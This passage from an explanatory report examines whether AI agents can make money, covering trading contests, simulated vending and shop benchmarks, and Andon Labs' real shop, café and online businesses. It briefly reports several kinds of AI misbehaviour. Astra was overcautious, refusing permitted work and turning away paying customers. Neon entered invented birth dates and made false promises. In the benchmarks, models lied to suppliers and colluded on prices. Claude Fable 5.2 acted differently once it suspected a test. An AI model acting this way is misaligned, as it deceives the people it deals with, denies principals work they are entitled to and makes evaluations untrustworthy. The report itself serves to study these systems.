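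Skilled trading systems can also go unreported. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk, quoted in a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), expects that once AI trading strategies work, "you will not hear about it for a while", because trading on them will pay better than posting about them. The public record may then consist largely of systems that gambled and got lucky.

### What trading contests have found

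The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a series of contests in which AI models trade with real money without human help. In the first, in autumn 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency futures with leverage of up to 20 times. In the second (season 1.5), eight models traded assets that track US technology stocks, under four sets of instructions. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives results for both. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a similar contest, Agentic Trader, in which ten models traded on live currency data, each starting with $100,000, the same stake as in Suleyman's test.

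| Contest | Accounts | Stake each | Length | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 6 | $10,000 | 17 days | +22.3% | 2 of 6 in profit; worst −62.7% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | 32 | $10,000 | About two weeks | +34.6% | 6 of 32 in profit; about a third of all the money lost |
| Agentic Trader | 10 | $100,000 | Six weeks | +9.9% | Worst −15.1% |

(Reports of the first season agree about the winners but not the losers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31 percent according to Sina, and 42 percent in the founder's standings, which ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reproduces.)

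No account came near a tenfold gain. The best one would have reached it in under four months if it had kept gaining 34.6 percent every two weeks, but early gains in these contests are a very poor guide to later results. A trading log in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* shows Claude's account at $12,296 after 56 hours, slightly more than Qwen3-Max had when it won the season two weeks later, but Claude finished with a heavy loss.

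The models weren't trying to maximize their chance of a huge gain either. *Zero alpha*, by magnusross, mentions that people could bet on whether any model in the first season would reach $50,000. Six independent gamblers aiming only for that sum in fair bets would have had a 74 percent chance of at least one success. The best model ended with about $12,200. The s/T limit is the highest chance of success a determined gambler can have, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast for ordinary AI traders.

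Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck, and saw rankings change from one run to another. During development, fees wiped out the models' small gains, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer and larger positions. Dubins and Savage recommend a similar approach to a gambler facing bad odds. Qwen, the winner, made 43 trades and tended to use high leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 trades and lost more than half its money. A skilled trader would also trade less when fees are high, so the pattern is consistent with either skill or luck.

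According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such arenas and found that at least one model made a profit in each, but the median model was profitable in only two.

Consistent results would be better evidence of skill than a single high score, and there are hints of consistency. Models from Alibaba's Qwen family won both the first Alpha Arena season and the HKU contest, though a Qwen model had about a 1 in 10 chance of winning the second contest by luck alone. Aigazine reports that Grok 4.20 made money in all four of its season 1.5 accounts. If the six profitable results had been spread at random among the 32 accounts, the chance of any model making money in all four of its accounts would have been about 1 in 300. That figure greatly overstates the evidence for skill, because the four accounts traded the same few assets in the same two weeks, and one correct guess about the market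 could have lifted them all. Three of the four gains were also below 4 percent.

Agents running on the same model can get very different results. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, in which 3,505 agents running on one Qwen model traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies for up to 21 days, paying a 2.3 percent fee on every swap. Buying and selling again cost about 4.5 percent, so an agent that broke even before fees and traded its whole balance each time would lose half of it in 15 round trips. The median agent lost about half, but 16.2 percent made a profit, so a promoter could have chosen from more than 560 profitable agents to advertise the same model. The model can't explain any of these differences, and luck doesn't explain all of them, since users chose the settings and wrote strategies.

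Simulations allow many more repetitions. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six models through three periods of US stock market history, in 91 runs that each started with $100,000. Two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 period. Wang then subtracted the part of each return explained by exposure to the market and to common investment styles. No run had a statistically significant gain left that could be credited to stock picking. When Wang replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector, the agents' actual choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected by chance.

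That is fairly strong evidence against a large stock-picking edge in those agents. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the six models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones. The test could also have missed a small edge, since in a typical run only an edge of at least roughly 14 percent a year would have been statistically significant. Forecasting contests have the same difficulty. *Foresight Arena* (2026) calculates that it takes between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to reliably distinguish a slight advantage over the market from chance.

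### Does selling goods escape the problem?

Luck gives an AI only a limited chance of passing. The s/T limit applies to casino games and any other activity that breaks even on average and can't leave the AI in debt. An unskilled merchant in a competitive market would probably do no better than break even.

Suppose an AI spends $10,000 on each of ten products, and each has a 1 percent chance of bringing in $1 million and otherwise brings in nothing. The AI breaks even on average and has a 9.6 percent chance of at least one hit, almost the full 10 percent. Real stock usually keeps some value, which makes passing by luck less likely. If the AI can clear a failed product for $6,000, it breaks even on average with only a 0.4 percent chance of a hit per product, and it passes about 4 percent of the time.

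Skill would raise those chances, but a single pass would still be only modest evidence of skill. An AI that found hits five times as often would pass 40 percent of the time in the first shop and 18 percent in the second. A pass would therefore favor skill over luck by between 4 and 5 to 1, about the same as one announced run in the earlier example. Repeated attempts are a problem here too, especially with downloadable goods, because an operator can open hundreds of online shops for very little money. Manifold's $10,000 question could exclude such shops for the same reason it excludes gambling.

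Luck is a much less likely explanation when a shop grows in small steps. If each round of buying and selling is equally likely to add or remove 25 percent, the AI can multiply its money by ten in 11 rounds only if every round is good, which has about a 1 in 2,000 chance. This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent. A shop that sells the same hit product in all 11 may have been lucky only once, when it chose the product, so a judge would need to see the profits for each product separately.

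## How well do AI agents run simulated businesses?

The best AI agents now turn $500 into about $16,000 in a simulated year of running a vending machine. That is 33 times the stake, well above the tenfold growth in Suleyman's test, but the simulated business is much easier to run than the one he described. Researchers can repeat a simulation many times, though, which helps to rule out luck.

### How Vending-Bench 2 works

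The $16,000 comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark (standardized test) from Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems. The agent manages one vending machine in San Francisco for a fictional company. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email and places orders. The goods arrive at a storage facility, and the agent uses software tools to move them into the machine. Card payments reach its account automatically, but it has to collect the cash. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even the honest ones try to get as much money as they can from the agent. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can ask for refunds at any time.

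In the first version of the test described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a formula simulated the customers. For each product, an AI model chose a normal number of daily sales, a reference price, and an elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a drink sells 10 cans a day at a reference price of $2 and has an elasticity of 1.5. Raising the price by 20 percent, to $2.40, cuts sales by 30 percent, to 7 cans. If the agent buys the cans for $1 each, it earns $10 a day at the lower price and $9.80 at the higher one. If it buys them for $1.40, it earns at most $7 a day at either price. In this example, a bad deal with a supplier costs the agent far more than a slightly wrong price.

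The formula then adjusted sales for the weekday, month and weather, and cut them by up to half if the machine offered too many products. In the second version, sales still depend on price, weekday, season and weather.

A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, which is more text than the agent can see at once. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unsigned summary, puts the limit at 69,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which older text drops out. The agent can keep notes and set reminders to make up for the lost text. The summary also mentions a charge of $100 per million tokens the agent writes. A slide from Andon Labs, shown by AI Engineer (2026), lists Vending-Bench 2 at 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks at 175 or fewer.

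The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, normally averaged over five runs. Unsold stock counts for nothing.

### The latest scores

The newest figures, from mid-November, are in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short post by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 twelfth. The other scores below are from September. Those for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and each is an average of six runs.

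| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the $500 stake |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 21.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18.5 |

Luck is a very poor explanation for these averages. Under the s/T limit, an agent making only fair bets would have at most about a 3 percent chance of averaging $15,515 over five runs. Luck is even less plausible because a gambler would usually get such an average from one enormous win and four losses, while GPT-6 Astra's margin of $1,074 suggests that its runs ended fairly close together. The order of the top two is much less certain, because Gemini leads by only $970.

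GPT-6 Astra still leads GPT-6 Sol if the agents pay their own compute costs, but by about $380 instead of about $1,090. Andon Labs put the price of a simulated year at $810 for Astra, more than the whole stake, and at $104 for Sol.

All of these agents are far below what Andon Labs thinks is possible. *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the company's estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is 26 percent of that. The best result has been rising by $822 a month, according to Andon Labs' linear fit to the record scores, and at that pace would reach $63,000 in almost five years. An ordinary person might do much worse than the estimate. The one person who tried the benchmark's first version, for five hours and with no preparation, finished with $844.

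### Is this the tenfold growth that Suleyman asked for?

Every model in September's top ten turned $500 into well over $5,000, which is more than tenfold growth. Suleyman's essay gave a deadline of only a few months for tenfold growth, though. If Gemini 4 Carbon's balance rose by the same amount every day, it would pass $5,000 after about 103 days. If it rose by the same percentage every month, it would need almost eight months. The first assumption is probably more accurate because a single machine can sell only a limited amount each day, so the best agents may well meet the deadline.

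The main problem with the multiple is that it depends on the stake being tiny. An agent that started with $100,000 would still have one vending machine, and if it made the same profit of about $16,000, its money would grow by 16 percent. In the first version, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini $2,500 instead of $500, and it sold only slightly more. That model often failed for other reasons, so the experiment is weak evidence, but one machine clearly can't make use of unlimited capital.

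To earn $900,000 a year at Gemini's rate, an agent would need 57 machines. It would have to find sites, buy or lease the machines, and pay people to fill them. In the simulation, the agent's employer provides its one machine, and the agent restocks it through tools without paying wages. Paying a person $25 a visit to restock it twice a week would cost $2,600 a year, about a sixth of the best agent's profit. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, does cover vending at several scales and the work done at each site.

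### What has changed since the first version

In early 2025, agents' main problem was losing track of what they were doing. The first Vending-Bench stopped each run after 2,000 messages and counted unsold stock in the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, but its worst run made no sales and ended at $476. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models, Sonnet and o3-mini, ended with more than $500 in cash.

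Most failures started with a small misunderstanding about deliveries. A supplier gave an arrival date, and the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived, instead of waiting a few hours as a person would. In one run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, it emailed the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". In its worst run, o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

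The evidence that memory limits cause the agents' breakdowns is weak. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models the two dates were barely correlated (0.17). GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Backlund and Petersson concluded that long input could not by itself explain the breakdowns.

The leading models have mostly overcome this. Andon Labs finds that the top performers use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse, and are good at finding cheap stock. The second version has better planning tools, which must have helped, but it is also longer and has more hostile suppliers. Progress has been uneven from one model to the next. Grok 4.3 lost nearly everything, finishing with an average of $35, while Grok 4.7 made over $10,000. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5.

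### Agents against each other

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine. They can start price wars, trade goods or cooperate, but each gets its own score. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the agents emailing one another under pseudonyms.

This adds something that a formula for customers can't supply, namely rivals who respond. In September, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other. Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530, which was 27 percent less than it made alone. Grok's average fell by 25 percent, to $7,930, and that of Opus by 12 percent, to $8,094. All three still multiplied their stake at least 15 times. Arena scores are harder to compare over time, because a model's result depends on which opponents it meets and on whether they agree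 to keep prices high. (Dishonesty also affects the scores in both versions, since all three models lied to suppliers to get better prices.)

### Other simulated firms

Researchers have since built larger businesses for agents to run. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents make up the entire supply chain of a small coffee economy. They act as farmers, roasters and retailers and trade with one another for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximize its own net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra.

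*MerchantBench* (2026) is closer to the online shop that Suleyman had in mind. Eight models each ran a store for 365 simulated days, using 26 tools. The researchers tested every model with two kinds of agent software and repeated each combination three times, making 48 runs. They recorded fines, customer ratings and problem orders as well as net assets, so an agent that makes money by treating customers badly looks worse than it would on profit alone.

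In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent can run up to four stores at once for a simulated year, in an environment based on data from the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did best. Different models have won different simulations, perhaps partly because the simulations tested different sets of models, but this is still a reason not to treat a high score on one simulation as a general measure of business ability.

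*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison with people. In its simulation, an agent runs a shop that buys from suppliers and sells abroad. Even the best model did substantially worse than strategies designed by humans, so the models missed a lot of profit, as they also seem to with vending machines, given the $63,000 estimate. The result doesn't show that a typical shopkeeper would beat the models, because people who design a strategy can study the simulation before they play it.

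### What a simulation leaves out

An agent may realize that its business is simulated. Claude Fable 5.2 did, and it recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. 新智元, relaying Andon Labs' account, reports that the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customer complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices and paid about 40 percent more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the poor result, but its twelfth place probably still understates what it could do in a business it believed was real.

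The simulation's biggest omission for Suleyman's purposes is the search for customers. A vending machine sells familiar products to people who are already walking past, but his agent would have to design a product and persuade strangers to buy it, and most new products attract little interest. The simulation also uses a formula to fix a product's normal level of sales, so a new product can't become a huge hit, which an agent may need to pass Suleyman's test.

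The simulated agent also begins with a working bank account, an email address and storage for its goods. Real banks and online marketplaces want to know who is behind an account and can freeze it if something looks wrong. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) tested seven agents with real money. Service providers blocked one agent's outgoing email because it had sent so much, and none of the seven earned any revenue.

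Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers, but a real online shop also has to deal with stolen credit cards, false claims that a parcel never arrived, and messages from people pretending to be its bank. Fraudsters choose their targets, and if a trick works on one agent, they can try it on every other agent running on the same model.

Honest competitors also adapt. An agent that finds a cheap supplier in the single-player version keeps that advantage until the supplier raises its prices or closes. In a real market, other sellers can find the same supplier, copy the product and undercut the agent's price within weeks. The Arena simulates some of this competition, but with only a few rivals, all AI models that start with the same $500.

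## What happens when AI agents run real businesses?

AI agents running real businesses have mostly lost money. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, also puts agents in charge of real vending machines, a shop, a café and, in its newest experiment, 15 online businesses. By its own account, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. The shop and the café were still losing money in September 2026, and all the online businesses lost money.

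### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, is a benchmark in which AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon took part. Faisal (2026) describes the conditions in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, for a total stake of $15,000. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, card payments through Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email. The agent in charge could start sub-agents to take over parts of the work. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours.

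The rules required the agents to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The rules also banned cold outreach (approaching strangers to sell to them). The ban probably didn't reduce the agents' earnings much, since the agents Bottleneck Labs tested sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing.

Time was a bigger constraint. The task in Suleyman's essay is to design a product, have a factory make it and ship it to a buyer, which no agent could realistically do in 77 hours. The agents chose quick services instead, such as same-day funeral programs and the energy-code reports that builders need for permits.

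| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon | All 15 businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 | $826 |
| Spending (revenue plus loss) | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 | $3,568 |
| Total loss | $447 | $1,013 | $1,282 | $2,742 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 | $183 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $18, $254 | $95, $503 | $130, $311 | $18, $503 |

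The 15 businesses in MMM-Bench lost a total of $2,742, or 18 percent of the stake, in a little over three days. That excludes the cost of compute, which Andon Labs did not publish, as Faisal points out. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of compute in 72 hours, or $400 each. At that rate, the 15 businesses would have used about $6,400 of compute, more than twice the recorded loss, and each would have needed a profit of roughly $430 to cover its share.

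### Why a model with no sales came first

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything. Andon Labs said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It filed 21 requests for human help, which the experiment did not allow. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, including in a transaction involving a Santa actor who was available within the 24 hours.

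That calculation was correct for this contest. The three models together got back 23 cents for every dollar they spent, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all of them. But the same strategy would fail Suleyman's test, which requires turning $100,000 into $1 million.

Sales are more informative than the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2, which came only twelfth in the simulated vending business, made 11 of the 12 sales here, one for every $156 it spent. At that rate, Gemini 4 Neon would have made nine sales with the money it spent, but it made one. Astra would have made about three, so its lack of sales could be due to bad luck as well as excessive caution. The difference in profit between Fable and Neon is much less informative, because it is only about $50 per business and a single business accounted for half of Fable's loss.

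All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Fable converted 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, whereas businesses run by people typically convert about 4 percent. At Fable's rate, eleven sales imply about 650 clicks. If Fable had converted 4 percent of those clicks at the same average price, its five businesses would have brought in about $1,640 against spending of $1,711, a total loss of about $70. This assumes that extra orders cost almost nothing to fill, which is plausible for a report that the AI writes itself. Andon Labs concludes that the best models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. That seems fair for Fable if compute costs are excluded.

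Results varied widely between businesses. Rescheck Desk, which sold the energy-code reports, took in $316 from four customers and recovered 70 cents of each dollar it spent. Same Day Funeral Programs had the most revenue of all 15 businesses, $338 from two customers, but also lost the most. It spent about $420 to win and serve each customer, and each paid $169. Two sales are too few to estimate a conversion rate well, so the agent had some excuse for continuing, but a cautious owner would probably have cut the advertising sooner.

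Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the other two passed to a human. It did so partly by twice entering made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and by promising customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to invent a birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity".

### Project Vend

The earlier trials lasted much longer. The first, Project Vend, began in 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a small vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent, named Claudius, owned the machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices, and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

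People did the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company's staff restock the machines and help with ordering when an agent asks, and that they charge the agent a fee. The fee makes the accounts more realistic than those of the simulated machine.

The first phase lasted several weeks, and the shop lost money. IntuitionLabs blames the loss on a discount scheme and other errors. The agent also gave products away, turned down good deals and hallucinated that it had a body, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs post. Most of these are mistakes that few human shopkeepers would make, even inexperienced ones.

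In the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and results improved a lot. By August, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of more than $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that six months after installation the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. A year after installation, he doubted that humans could do much better.

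This is the best result Andon Labs has reported from a real business, but the company was reporting on its own trial. The setting was also favorable. The machine stood in an office full of potential customers who could tell the agent on Slack exactly what they wanted, so it never had to find customers or guess what they might like.

An AI agent running a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the gifts included a PlayStation 5. The story came out in December 2025, around the time Andon Labs thought the best models had become able to run a vending machine profitably. The bankruptcy doesn't necessarily contradict that view, because an agent may do well with friendly customers and badly with customers who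 set out to trick it. The reporters wanted a story, but a successful online shop would attract people who try to trick its agent for money.

### The shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop on Union Street in San Francisco, with a three-year lease. Its agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude models and started with $100,000, the same stake as in Suleyman's test. Luna had authority over stock, prices, opening hours and supplier contracts, and chose the two people who would work at the register, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Luna spent about $13,000 in its first weeks.

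It is not entirely clear how independent the agent is. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a text in the agent's name, Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made deals with artists and changed the work schedule without prior human approval. When a checkout tool broke, it turned to the humans it calls the Board. A reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted on Slashdot, had the impression that people had to rubber-stamp every decision.

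The best-documented case falls between these accounts. In August 2026, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it, and someone had to remind it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. So the agent seems to make routine decisions alone while people keep a veto over serious ones, an arrangement compatible with Suleyman's essay.

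Luna's choice of stock has been poor. The shop sells board games, books, candles, soap dispensers and a few snacks, and by late April the agent had ordered too many candles, according to the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). When the SFGate reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September, the shop was empty despite being in a good location for foot traffic. The reporter could not buy a can of Olipop, a brand of soda, from the clerk and had to ask Luna, which takes orders over a telephone on the counter. Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

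The clerks do much of the work of running the shop. One told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt he was running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor empty. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still calls Luna a decent manager, mainly because it is flexible when employees need time off.

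By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, a loss of about $8,000 a month. Revenue fell far short of the compute cost, let alone wages and rent. Suppose the shop keeps half of every sale after paying for the goods and employs one clerk for seven hours a day at $25 an hour. It would need $350 of sales a day, or about 18 purchases of $20, to cover that wage. On the day IEEE Spectrum spoke to the clerk, two customers came in during the first hour, and both took free pins and stickers and bought nothing.

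The most recent figure comes from a photo in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (December 2, 2026). A screen in the shop lists the current model as Claude Fable 5.2 and shows $26,247.21 without a label. This could be the remaining balance or total sales since April, and Luna is far from $1 million in either case. If it is the balance, losses have risen to about $13,000 a month, and the money will run out early in 2027. If it is total sales, the shop has been taking in about $110 a day, which is not enough to pay the clerk in the example above.

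### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with a budget of just over $21,000 and an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make and serve the coffee, and Mona manages them over Slack, buys supplies and deals with the authorities. According to Fortune, Andon Labs' agents advertised jobs at its businesses, screened applicants and interviewed them by phone.

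In May the press gave two opposite accounts of how the café was doing. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in sales in its first two weeks. Kotaku wrote that Mona had spent much of its budget in less than a month and was bad at the job. Their figures were compatible, but PYMNTS judged the café by its sales and Kotaku by its remaining cash.

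The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports figures that help reconcile the conflicting accounts. The café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, and less than $5,000 of its original budget remained. It had therefore spent at least $21,700, including about $16,000 from the budget and everything it had earned. Much of this went on one-time set-up costs. Any café that has just paid for its equipment will have a poor bank balance, whoever runs it, and sales of $4,659 don't show that the café is doing well if it costs more than that to run.

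Whether the café can break even depends on its regular costs. Sales in the first two weeks averaged about $333 a day. If a barista costs $25 an hour, including payroll taxes, an eight-hour day costs $200, which leaves $133 for ingredients, rent and everything else. A second barista would cost more than that. Sales may also fall after the opening weeks. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes the café's 50 to 80 daily customers as curious, and some of them presumably came to see the AI and will not become regulars.

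Mona's errors mostly involved supplies. *5th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own list. The agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame. Kotaku adds that the agent kept forgetting to order bread.

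Mona was also tiring to work for. One barista, who thought the pay was good, complained that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to cover purchases with his own money. An employee who lends the business money and answers questions at midnight is subsidizing it, much as volunteers would, but the accounts don't show this subsidy. Andon Labs put limits on this, and said it would have stepped in if Mona had set the pay too low.

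Mona also put too little effort into finding customers. One visitor walked past the café twice because the sign was so easy to miss, and emailed the agent about it (Business Today, 2026). A better sign would probably have cost less than the items in the Hall of Shame.

Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* puts the café's loss under Gemini at $6,000. That is much less than the fall in the bank balance by May, perhaps because it leaves out the set-up costs. In September, after the change of model, Andon Labs reported that both the café and the shop were still losing money, according to technews, and cited high rent and the wages of human staff as reasons.

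### Poor judgment, or something else?

The agents' clearest failures of judgment came when they had the information they needed or could easily have got it. Mona could have asked the staff about a stove before buying the eggs. Luna could have sold some candles before ordering more. The newsroom agent knew what its stock had cost when it gave the stock away. Avoiding these mistakes didn't require unusual business talent, and they are more like the errors seen in the early 2025 simulations than the bad luck of a competent owner.

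Other failures are due to limited access. Luna knows its shop through photos, messages and a telephone, and its mistakes with the coaster and the lollipops were errors of sight and hearing. An agent with a better camera view of the floor might make the same business decisions and avoid both. Sign-up forms are a similar obstacle. An AI has no birth date to enter, so it has to lie, ask a person or give up. Getting stuck on a form doesn't show that an agent would fail at commerce. In Suleyman's essay, a human handles such formalities, so MMM-Bench was stricter than his test in this respect.

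Caution explains much of Astra's result. It refused to accept terms of service for a business, perhaps because it was respecting a limit on its authority, as many owners would want. It also lost sales by misreading a rule and turning away customers it could have served. A test that records only profit doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of caution.

The short duration matters most in MMM-Bench, which lasted three days. That is barely enough time to find out which advertisements work, and the businesses had no reviews or returning customers. The contest also took place just before Christmas, when demand for many products is unusual. Lack of time is a much weaker explanation for the shop's results, because it has been open for almost eight months.

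All of these trials also lack a human comparison. Andon Labs did not give people $1,000 and 77 hours under the same rules, and most people might have lost money too. Many human owners lose money on a new shop or café in the first year, especially in expensive cities. The losses show that agents cannot yet reliably make a profit, but they are weak evidence that a person would have done better with the same lease and budget. The eggs and Fable's conversion rate, which was less than half of what human businesses typically achieve, are better evidence of a gap between agents and people.

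Repeated runs would also help, because there is only one Andon Market and nobody can tell how much of its loss comes from the model rather than the location, the rent or the original idea. Andon Labs has begun copying its real businesses into simulations, which ZenML calls digital clones, so that it can run the same situation many times.

The company also has a commercial interest in the outcome. All 15 businesses in MMM-Bench ran on Pion, its platform for autonomous companies. In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering Pion to others as a research preview with a waiting list. Users can hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone and banking. The company therefore benefits if people believe its agents are nearly ready, so its expectation that the shop and the café will eventually make money deserves some skepticism. Its published results do not look like advertising, though,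 since every business in MMM-Bench lost money and the company did not have to create a test that its product would fail.

Andon Labs says it opened the platform to see many more experiments, in many more industries, than it could run itself. Some of those businesses will probably make a profit by luck, so outsiders will also need to see the failures, the compute costs and the hours people worked.

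## Has any AI already passed?

No AI is publicly known to have passed Suleyman's test, though several people have claimed a pass or something close to one. Peter Diamandis, the podcast host who discussed the test with Suleyman in December 2025, makes the boldest claim, writing in *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* that the test is "already being passed". His only evidence is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became a millionaire on paper in October 2024.

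To check a claim like this, one has to know who supplied the stake, who made the decisions, where the money came from and what it cost to earn. It also matters whether outsiders can check the accounts and how many similar attempts failed.

### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in New Zealand, built Truth Terminal and let it post jokes and manifestos on X from June 2024. A month later the bot told the investor Marc Andreessen that it needed money for hardware, technical support and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. On 10 October an anonymous account showed the bot GOAT, a new memecoin named after an obscene internet picture that the bot kept mentioning. Memecoins are joke cryptocurrencies whose prices depend mostly on attention. The bot endorsed GOAT, the price soared, and people sent more and more tokens to the bot and to Ayrey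 (Walker, 2025, *An AI became a crypto millionaire*).

The new money in Truth Terminal's wallet was mostly gifts, which would have been worth just as much if the bitcoin had sat untouched. The Daily Dot traced them to memecoin traders donating to the project. Diamandis writes that the wallet went from $50,000 to over $1 million, which implies that the bot turned one sum into the other, and the title of Coinspeaker's *Autonomous AI Bot ‘Truth Terminal’ Made Over $500K from $20K Investment* suggests a clever purchase. Andreessen said that his money was an unconditional research grant to the bot and its creator, and that he had nothing to do with GOAT.

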